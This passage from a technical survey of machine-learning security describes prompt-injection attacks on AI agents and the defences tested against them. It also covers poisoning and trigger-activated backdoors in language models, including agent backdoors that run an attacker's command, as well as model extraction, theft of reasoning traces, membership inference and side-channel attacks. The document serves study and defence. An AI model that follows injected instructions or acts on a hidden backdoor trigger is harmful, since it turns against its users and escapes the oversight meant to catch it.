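The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the team did not test them all in the same way. The team also deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, so the study does not show how much an attack would cost a criminal. *AutoDojo* (2026) provides some evidence that it need not cost much. Its attack uses a small number of queries to a language model that rewrites the injected text. The attack had some success against four of five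 defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini.

The exception was Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a security policy outside the model, so it can block an action even if the model follows an injected instruction. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also tested Progent. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a workplace chat application, 19% in a banking one and never in an office one. With Progent, a standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, and an attack adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adapted attack was a single handwritten template, so a more determined attacker might do better. Still, checks outside the model held up better in these two tests than most of the defences in the table.

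Developers have meanwhile made the models themselves harder to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, a contestant had to make an agent do something harmful and usually also keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. In one scenario, contestants had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Across the contest, attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

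Those rates are per attempt, so they understate the danger from persistent attackers. At 0.5%, someone who makes 1,000 attempts can expect about five successes, and successes in the contest rose roughly in proportion to attempts. But contestants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, while an outsider planting text on a web page would usually know much less.

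Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI applied adversarial training to language models on a much larger scale. They trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, together with a varied group of defending models. They rewarded the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original task. As in the min–max formula above, each side trained against an improving opponent, but here the attacker was also a model. The run used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

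By autumn 2026, attacks saved from the public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this meant the problem was solved. In each of 100 invented scenarios, 16 agents shared notes and made up to 320 attempts to get a target model to take an action unrelated to the user's request. Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker and the most robust target. When the attacking agents also ran Argon, it withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios, but all 320 in only 66. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 10 scenarios, and each of three open-weight models held out in one.

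The attacker's ability mattered a great deal. Agents running three weaker Gemini models did not break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts. A model that looks secure today may therefore become vulnerable when a stronger attacker appears. The test was harsh in some respects, since Google's team switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini. The team also chose harmless actions for most of the attacker's goals, so a model could not resist just by recognising dangerous actions.

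### Poisoning and backdoors

In poisoning, the attacker acts before or during training. An attacker who can add examples to the training data does not need to control the training program, because ordinary training learns from whatever examples it receives. Companies that train language models, for example, collect much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish. A spam filter may learn from messages that its users, including spammers with accounts, have marked as legitimate. Someone with access to the finished model may also be able to corrupt it directly, for instance by flipping bits in the memory that holds its weights.

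The toy spam filter shows how training turns bad data into a backdoor. For each message, training changes the weight of every word in it by

−η(p − y)

where p is the filter's estimated probability of spam, y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Suppose η is 0.1 and the attacker gets the message "free prize zorvane" into the training data with the label "legitimate". The made-up word has no weight yet, so s = 3.5 and p = 0.97. Training lowers all three weights by about 0.097.

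Genuine spam that contains "free" and "prize" pushes those two weights back up. No other message contains "zorvane", so nothing raises its weight, and each further copy of the poisoned message lowers it again. If ordinary mail holds the other two weights steady, about 180 copies bring it down to −6. "Free prize zorvane" then has a score of −2.5, or an 8% chance of being spam, and the filter lets it through. "Free prize" still has a 97% chance. The made-up word is the trigger, and a test on ordinary mail will not reveal the backdoor because the word never occurs there. The attacker needs access twice, first to plant the association in the training data and later to put the trigger in a message.

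Backdoors in neural networks work in much the same way, although the association is spread over many weights. The trigger may be a small pattern in the corner of a picture or a phrase in a prompt. Attackers who cannot choose the labels of their examples can still alter correctly labelled ones so that the model associates the trigger with the class they want. Researchers call this a clean-label attack.

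### The 250-document study

Until recently, researchers usually described poisoning of language models as a percentage of the training data. One earlier experiment let the attacker control 0.1% of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the percentage or the absolute number of poisoned samples matters. The team was mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

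They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The rest, all at the two smaller sizes, received either half or twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained an extract of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable.

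One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 the attack succeeded at every model size. It raised perplexity by more than 200, when a rise of 50 already meant noticeably damaged text. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Because the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the extra text did not weaken the attack. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example.

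The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other experiments. In one, the team continued training an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A larger training set may therefore be easier to poison, because it offers more places to plant the same few documents.

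The study did not establish that such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. Developers train a text predictor further to turn it into an assistant, a step called post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test the gibberish backdoor after a realistic version of this step, and they chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without post-training. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more examples.

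A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor can survive post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used three stages of clean post-training to turn the models into agents. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. When the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur in ordinary work, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, even the largest model did so on only 10.5% of prompts.

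The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger. A company that tests only how well the agent works could therefore miss the backdoor. Hu and colleagues suggest checking an agent's commands before they run, because this doesn't require knowing the trigger.

A backdoor can survive post-training, but nobody has shown this with as few as 250 poisoned documents or in a model as large as today's leading ones. The two studies therefore do not show that 250 documents can take over a commercial agent. The 2026 experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using the rare string and the largest model, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. They did not try the more effective file-path trigger with 2,500 documents.

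### What the work requires

To attack an image classifier, a researcher needs a trained model, some labelled pictures and a computer, all of which are easy to get. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes free software that runs the fast gradient sign method with one function call. With RobustBench, a free library with a public leaderboard, a researcher can download a robust classifier and 50 test pictures in a few lines of code, then compare a new attack with published results on the same model.

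Attacking a language model can take even less equipment. In a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, contestants typed their attacks into a web page. For some poisoning experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface, so the training ran on OpenAI's computers.

Defences and pretraining experiments cost far more. Training the classifier that reached 74% on CIFAR-10 took more than 10²¹ operations, and few universities could pay for 72 language models or a run the size of GPT-Red's. But the work in many papers on evasion and prompt injection requires only a modest computer or an account with a model provider. Researchers can do it from anywhere, without measuring instruments or access to the machine that runs the model, and other groups can repeat it if the model is still available.

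## Attacks that learn secrets by querying the model

An account with a model provider is also enough for attacks on confidentiality. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends chosen inputs and uses the answers to work out something secret, such as the model's weights or whether one person's medical record was in the training data.

### What an ordinary interface gives away

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights on their own computers. Customers send inputs through an application programming interface (API) and get answers back. An API can return only a label, such as "spam", but many have returned more. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues found in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all sent high-precision confidence scores with their labels. Some language-model APIs have returned the probabilities of the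 most likely next tokens and offered a setting called logit bias, which raises or lowers the score of any token the customer chooses.

Customers have good reasons to want these details. A bank might approve a loan automatically at 99% confidence and ask an employee to check it at 60%. But an attacker also learns far more per query from these numbers than from a label alone.

### Solving for the weights of a linear model

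Suppose the toy spam filter also adds a constant b to every total before turning it into a confidence score p. Let xᵢ be 1 if word i is in the message and 0 if it is not, so that w·x is the sum of the weights of the words present. An attacker who sees p can work back to the total:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Each query now gives one linear equation. A filter that uses d words has d weights and one constant, b, so d + 1 queries are enough as long as no equation follows from the others. The simplest queries are an empty message and each word alone. If the empty message scores 50%, b is 0. If "free" scores 81.8%, its weight is 1.5, and if "prize" scores 88.1%, its weight is 2. A filter with 10,000 words would take 10,001 queries, or about $5 at the lowest price Google let model owners charge in 2016.

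Tramèr and colleagues tried this on Amazon's service, using models they had trained in their own accounts as targets. They copied a handwritten-digit classifier with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

An attacker who sees only labels can search for inputs where the label flips. At each such input, the model's score equals its decision threshold, which gives the attacker an equation in the model's parameters. Finding each of these inputs takes many queries. For some types of model, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries without confidence scores, but the copies they made still matched the originals on more than 99% of the input space.

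### Exact, equivalent and similar copies

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguished several goals for model extraction, which the table lists from most to least demanding.

| Kind of copy | What has to match | Can queries alone achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The architecture and every weight | Not for many neural networks |
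| Functionally equivalent | The output for every possible input | Approximately, for some small networks |
| High-fidelity | The original's answers on a chosen kind of input, including its mistakes | To a large extent |
| Accurate | The correct answers, whatever the original gives | Yes, this is the easiest goal |

An exact copy is often impossible because different weights can produce identical outputs. In many networks, doubling the incoming weights and bias of one neuron (a unit in a layer) and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, makes no difference either.

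An attacker's motive determines what kind of copy they need. A thief who wants a free spam filter needs accuracy, preferably without the original's mistakes, such as blocking job offers. A spammer preparing an evasion attack needs fidelity to the original, because a message that gets past the copy is useful only if it also gets past the original.

### Algebraic extraction of ReLU networks

Researchers have tried to make equivalent copies mainly of networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output therefore follows straight lines that bend wherever a neuron switches on or off, and an attacker can calculate the weights from these bends.

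Take a network with a single neuron, f(x) = 4 · max(2x₁ − 3x₂, 0). The attacker doesn't know these numbers but varies the inputs until the slope changes, say at x = (3, 2), where 2x₁ − 3x₂ = 0. The attacker then measures how sharply the output bends in a direction Δ, using a small step h:

bend(Δ) = [f(x + hΔ) + f(x − hΔ) − 2f(x)] / h

On a straight stretch this is zero. Here it is 8 when only x₁ changes and 12 when only x₂ changes, so the sizes of the two weights are in the ratio 2 to 3. Raising both inputs together gives 4. Weights with the same sign would have given 20, so these two have opposite signs.

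That still leaves two candidates, (2, −3) and (−2, 3), which produce the same bends. With one neuron, the attacker can choose between them by seeing on which side the output is flat. In a larger network the other neurons obscure this, so choosing takes a separate step. Once the attacker knows the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

The approach comes from *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), which borrowed ideas from codebreaking. It copied a digit classifier with 100,000 weights using about 3 million queries, but the time needed to choose the signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) made that step much faster and applied it to a network with 1.2 million weights. However, *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues,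 2025) pointed out that this experiment treated the sizes of the weights as known. Attacks that also had to find the sizes generally stalled after the third layer.

Liu and colleagues extracted weights from eight layers, each with only eight neurons. Their attack on a classifier for small colour pictures took more than 900 million queries and almost 20 hours. It recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but it recovered every weight needed to compute the output for only 73% of the input space. About 98% of this network's weights are in the first layer, so missing a few weights in later layers barely lowers the 99.9% figure but can make the output wrong for many inputs. On a network with 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

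The attack also needs very precise answers. Liu and colleagues assumed 64-bit arithmetic, but commercial models may run on 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. The usual 16-bit format holds about three significant digits, so rounding erases the tiny changes the attack depends on, such as a change from 1 to 1.0001.

Other researchers have reduced the information an attacker needs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presented the first label-only method whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found an exception for neurons that are almost always on. An attacker can measure a neuron only where it switches between on and off, and finding such a point for these neurons becomes exponentially harder as the network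 gets deeper.

In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo completed the first label-only attack on trained deep networks using only queries (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). The networks had four or six layers of 16 neurons, and the copies produced by the attack agreed with them on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figure doesn't directly measure agreement on real pictures.

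That attack requires knowledge of the architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not, provided the API returns raw outputs. It tests possible neuron counts for a layer, increasing the count by one each time. If the count is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra neuron.

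Some networks resist any method of this kind. Jagielski and colleagues proved that a network can output zero almost everywhere, so that an attacker must search by trial and error for the one small region where the output differs. With 8-bit pixels as input, a network only 30 neurons wide can require on the order of 256¹⁰, or 10²⁴, queries. The proof assumes that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, so it does not cover an attacker who measures the machine's power use.

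### The last layer of a language model

These methods do not carry over to commercial language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains that such models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change the input in tiny steps. The models are also orders of magnitude larger, contain many components besides ReLUs and return rounded answers.

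The team did recover one layer. To choose the next token, a language model first computes a list of n numbers, its hidden state, and the last layer W turns these into a score for every token:

scores = W · hidden state

A model may score 100,000 tokens, but its hidden state contains only n numbers, where n is a few thousand. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same n columns of the output matrix W. If n were 2, all the lists would lie on one plane, however many tokens there were. The attacker collects the scores for many random prompts and counts how many lists are linearly independent. The count stops rising at n. The lists also reveal W, but with its columns mixed together in an unknown way.

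OpenAI's API returned only the few highest token probabilities, but the team used logit bias to push other tokens into that group and work out their probabilities too. The team recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 and found that their hidden states held 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. It estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

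### Training a copy on the answers

An attacker can also record a model's outputs for many inputs and train another model to reproduce them. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models. It doesn't require knowing the architecture, but it produces only a similar model. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that, for many learning methods, the number of examples needed to imitate a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with the network's depth. Trained networks don't have random weights, so a copy can still learn much of what the original does well.

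The largest known attempts have targeted language models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful training material. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

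Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. This is evidence of who sent the queries, but it doesn't measure how much the copying improved the resulting models. China has rejected such accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American developers have also been accused of training on other people's data without permission.

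The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is especially valuable to someone trying to copy the model, because it shows the steps as well as the result. Providers therefore hide it, but some send it to the customer encrypted and ask for it back with the next request. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (July 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not tied these encrypted blocks closely enough to the customer, conversation and model they came from. The team used this flaw to recover readable reasoning from all three. They had no originals to compare it with, but its length closely matched the token counts that the APIs reported.

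The flaw also exposed users' secrets. Developers had published records of their sessions that contained encrypted parts they couldn't read. The team recovered 62 API keys and 33 passwords belonging to real users from those parts. After the team informed the providers, its attacks stopped working. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published that September, describes an effort by others to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The company traced that effort back to the first week of July.

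Hiding a model's reasoning makes copying harder but does not prevent it. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) used a model to write plausible reasoning from the question, the answer and sometimes a summary. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind in which a small model scored 76.0% on a mathematics test after training on reconstructed reasoning and 68.4% after training on answers alone.

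### Membership inference

If a model learned from the records of an HIV clinic's patients, membership in the training data would by itself reveal a diagnosis. Training lowers the loss on the examples a model sees, so the simplest attack sets a threshold τ and guesses "member" whenever

−ln p < τ

where p is the model's confidence in the correct label. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this on a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. On an even mix of members and non-members, the guesses were right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which should have been the surest cases, only 48% were members. Some pictures are so easy that any good model gives them a low loss, whether or not it has seen them before.

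Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, allows for the difficulty of each picture. The attacker trains many "shadow" models similar to the target, half of them with the picture in their training data and half without it. For each shadow model, the attacker computes φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), the formula that also exposes the spam filter's weights. These values roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker can describe each half by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The last step is to query the target and compare its φ with the two curves:

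Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

N is the height of a bell curve at φ, and a large Λ suggests that the target trained on the picture.

Suppose that for a difficult picture φ averages 6 in models that trained on it and 2 in models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target has φ = 5, or 99.3% confidence, then Λ is about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy picture the averages might be 6.2 and 6.0. A target with φ = 7, or 99.9% confidence, then gives Λ ≈ 1.2, which is almost no evidence. By the loss threshold, the easy picture would have seemed more likely to be a member.

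Average accuracy is a poor measure of membership inference attacks. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can expose anybody. They therefore fix a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly calls members, and report the share of true members it finds. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss-threshold attack found none of the members and LiRA found 8.4%.

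Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% may be too high when members are rare. If there were 10,000 members among a million other people, LiRA would correctly identify 840 members but wrongly flag 1,000 non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA found 2.2% of members, so it would correctly identify 220 and wrongly flag 10.

*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes LiRA as the state of the art when the attacker can train enough shadow models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for CIFAR-10, at six minutes each. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that training enough models to measure success at low false-positive rates is often impractical. On a small language model, LiRA identified only 1.4% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

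### Model inversion and memorised data

Model inversion gives the attacker new information by reconstructing general features of a class, such as the typical face that a recognition system associates with a name. An attacker can similarly infer from the spam filter's largest weights which words were common in the spam it learned from, but not the contents of any single message.

Training-data extraction recovers individual training examples. Language models memorise some passages, so an attacker can generate a lot of text and use membership inference to pick out the parts that came from training data. A false positive is invented text that the attacker mistakes for a real record. Research that Carlini and colleagues cite suggests that a model may need some memorisation to perform as well as possible on new inputs, so developers may be unable to eliminate it without reducing performance.

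### Defences

Rate limits, which cap the number of queries per account, work best against attacks that need a huge number of queries. Sending 900 million queries one after another would take nearly three years at a tenth of a second each, roughly the speed of Amazon's service in 2016. But a limit does little to protect a linear model that an attacker can copy with 650 queries, and attackers can divide larger jobs among many accounts. The exchanges that Anthropic reported averaged roughly 700 per account. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

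Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Attackers respond by mixing their queries with ordinary customers' requests. They also buy records of legitimate users' past conversations, as Tom's Hardware reports, which leaves no suspicious queries to detect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data copiers collected by 90 to 99%. Even a 99% cut to 16 million exchanges would leave 160,000, about the size of DeepSeek's whole campaign.

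OpenAI has reported a similar improvement in protecting hidden reasoning. In its internal tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Attackers who adapt to the new defences may do better, as they did against prompt-injection defences.

Giving less detailed answers makes extraction harder, but only if much of the detail is removed. If the toy filter rounded its scores to whole percentages, "free" and "prize" would score 82% and 88%, and the attacker would calculate weights of 1.52 and 1.99 instead of 1.5 and 2. Removing the scores helps more, but it harms customers who rely on them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) treat this trade-off between security and usefulness as a central problem in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks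 and Defenses*. They add that existing theory cannot be used to predict how much an attacker could extract under given restrictions.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee, but for the training data. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

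Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε measures the loss of privacy, and δ is an allowance for failure. When both are small, adding or removing one person's record hardly affects which model training produces. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far any one example can shift the weights and adding random noise at each training step. These measures tend to make the model less accurate.

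The guarantee limits membership inference. If δ is 0, the share of members that an attack finds is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than 0.27% of members, whereas LiRA found 8.4% in the unprotected classifier. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, and the guarantee would allow an attack to find nearly all of them. Calling a model differentially private therefore means little without stating ε. The protection is also weaker for information that occurs in many records, such as a phone number in 100 documents.

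Differential privacy does not protect the model itself, and its guarantee holds even if the developer publishes the weights. If a company trained the 10,000-word spam filter with differential privacy, 10,001 queries would still recover its noisy weights, and the stolen filter would work as well as the original. Zhao and colleagues list differential privacy among the defences against extraction, but to hinder extraction, a company would have to add noise to the model's answers, which is separate from private training.

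## What running hardware reveals about a model's structure

A processor running a model takes time, draws current and moves data in and out of memory. An attacker who can measure any of these may learn what the model's interface hides, and adding noise to the model's answers does not hide this activity. Architecture is usually the easiest secret to recover this way, because the layers and their sizes determine how much work the processor does and in what order.

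### How a side-channel attack works

In a side-channel attack, a secret affects a computation, the computation affects something measurable, and the attacker reasons backwards from the measurement to the secret. Suppose a company sells access to a network of identical layers but keeps their number secret. The attacker owns the same kind of computer and finds that each layer takes 2 milliseconds, on top of 5 milliseconds for receiving the input and sending the answer. If the company's model takes 53 milliseconds, then

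number of layers = (53 − 5) / 2 = 24

Real measurements are noisy, so attackers repeat them. If random delays shift each run by about 10 milliseconds, an attacker cannot tell 24 layers from 25 with a single run, but the average of 400 runs is usually off by only about half a millisecond.

Cryptographers developed these methods in the 1990s. A smart card uses its secret key in every encryption, and the time and power it needs can depend slightly on the key. Paul Kocher published timing attacks on such keys in 1996. In 1999, he, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published a statistical method for extracting keys from power measurements.

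Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, point out that a cryptographic key is short and has a fixed length, while a neural network can have billions of weights, and how much they leak varies by layer. But a thief can still use a nearly correct architecture, whereas a key with a few wrong bits decrypts nothing. Every row of the table except the last follows their survey.

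| Channel | What the attacker measures | Access needed | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | How long inference takes | Often just ordinary queries | Number of layers, some properties of the input |
| Power | The current that the chip draws | A probe on the device, or software that can read a built-in sensor | Layer types and sizes, weights, inputs |
| Electromagnetic emission | Fields around a chip or cable | A sensor close to the hardware | Layer types and sizes, weights |
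| Cache | Which code or data another program has just used | A program on the same processor | Matrix sizes, and from them layer sizes |
| Memory access | Which addresses the model reads and writes | A probe on the memory, or control of the operating system | Layer sizes and connections |
| Contention on a shared GPU | Delays in the attacker's own work | A program on the same graphics processor | Layer types and sizes |
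| Network traffic | Size and timing of encrypted packets | A view of the connection between user and provider | Topics of prompts, parts of answers |

Who is at risk depends largely on the access an attack requires. Anyone who buys a smart camera can open it and attach a probe, but few people can get physical access to a server in a data centre. But cloud customers share processors with strangers, so an attacker may be able to rent time on the same machine.

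### Profiling a similar device

An attacker doesn't usually know in advance what each kind of layer looks like in a recording, so they first learn this through profiling. They run models with known architectures on a device like the target and record a trace of each run, which is the signal over the course of one computation. They label each part of the trace with the operation that produced it and train a classifier on the labeled traces. Once trained, the classifier can label a trace from the target.

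In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) measured the magnetic field around the power cable of a graphics processor (GPU). They profiled 500 networks with 70,933 steps in all. The sensor and the GPU ran on different clocks, so the team gave the GPU a short burst of heavy work before each run. They used the resulting spike to align the sensor's trace with the GPU's own log.

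The profile also worked on a second GPU of the same model in a different computer, where the classifier labelled 94.5% of the signal samples correctly. When the training data did not include the target's GPU model, accuracy depended on how similar the other GPUs were to the target. Profiles transferred well among three versions of the GTX 1080, but a profile from newer GPUs did poorly on an older GTX 960. The team kept the software versions constant throughout because an update could also change the signal.

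### Working out a layer's size from loop counts

Layers of different types leave different patterns, and larger layers of the same type take longer to run. An attacker who can count repeated operations can often calculate a layer's exact size. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) describes such an attack on image classifiers.

A convolutional layer in an image classifier slides small filters across a picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. Software commonly rearranges this work into a multiplication of two matrices, or grids of numbers, with three dimensions that matter:

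- m is the number of positions in the picture;
- k is the number of inputs to each weighted sum;
- n is the number of filters.

These matrices are often too large for the cache, the small, fast memory in which a processor keeps the data it is using. The program therefore cuts them into blocks and loops over the blocks. With blocks of P by Q,

passes over m = ⌈m / P⌉ and passes over k = ⌈k / Q⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The program also copies the n columns in narrow strips. Anyone can look up the block sizes in OpenBLAS, a free library that many machine-learning programs use for this. On the computer that Yan and colleagues attacked, P was 512, Q was 256 and each strip had 24 columns.

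Suppose the attacker has already found that the previous layer has 128 filters, so the next layer receives 128 values for every pixel. The attacker counts 11 strips, 5 passes over k and 7 passes over m for that next layer.

The 11 strips mean that n is between 241 and 264. Designers usually choose a multiple of 64, so the layer probably has 256 filters. The 5 passes mean that k is between 1,025 and 1,280. A square filter r pixels wide takes in 128 × r² values, which is 512 for r = 2, 1,152 for r = 3 and 2,048 for r = 4, so r must be 3.

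The 7 passes over m leave a range of 3,073 to 3,584, which contains four square numbers, so here the attacker also needs timing. OpenBLAS divides the last part of the work equally between the final two passes. If each of these takes 56.25% as long as a full pass, then

m = 5 × 512 + 2 × 0.5625 × 512 = 3,136 = 56 × 56

The layer therefore applies 256 filters of 3 by 3 pixels at 56 by 56 positions. VGG-16, one of the two classifiers that Yan and colleagues attacked, has a layer of this size. The attacker now knows that the filters contain 294,912 weights, but not their values.

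### Counting through the cache

Yan and colleagues got these counts by running a spying program on a different core of the processor that ran the classifier. Each core has some cache of its own, but the cores share the last and largest level.

The experiment used two standard techniques. In Flush+Reload, the spy and the victim share a copy of the library's code. The spy removes one instruction from the cache, waits, then times how long it takes to load again. A fast load, under 75 processor cycles in this experiment, means the victim has run the instruction in the meantime and so brought it back into the cache. In Prime+Probe, the spy fills part of the cache with its own data and later checks whether that data has become slow to load, which means the victim has displaced it. Prime+Probe works without shared code, which most cloud providers have disabled, but it is noisier. The spy checked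 two instructions in the copying routines every 2,000 cycles, and each burst of activity marked one call.

The team counted how many architectures remained possible after the attack. VGG-16 has five distinct types of layer. Each type has 32 plausible numbers of filters and 11 filter widths, or 352 options, so there are 352⁵ (about 5.4 trillion) combinations. ResNet-50 has more possibilities because some of its connections skip layers.

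| Target | Library | Before the attack | After Flush+Reload | After Prime+Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | OpenBLAS | 5.4 × 10¹² | 16 | 16 |
| VGG-16 | Intel MKL | 5.4 × 10¹² | 64 | 1,936 |
| ResNet-50 | OpenBLAS | 6 × 10⁴⁶ | 512 | 512 |
| ResNet-50 | Intel MKL | 6 × 10⁴⁶ | 6,144 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The attacker chooses among the remaining candidates by training each one and comparing it with the original. Yan and colleagues estimate that this costs about $2,000 for 16 candidates and $74,000 for 512, assuming two days of GPU time per candidate at $3 an hour. The last figure in the table is so large because Intel's library handles small matrices in a single loop, which could not be tracked with Prime+Probe. Even with OpenBLAS, the attack gives only a range when m or k is no more than twice the block size, and it cannot distinguish a layer that shrinks the picture from a filter that skips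 positions.

Cloud providers can block the attack by reserving separate parts of the cache for different customers, though this slows processing somewhat. Another defence performs the block operations in a partly random order, which raises the number of candidate structures for VGG-16 from 16 to about 4 million. The attack dates from a time when companies such as Facebook ran much of their inference on CPUs. Large language models now run mainly on GPUs, which require different attack methods.

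### A $3 sensor on a power cable

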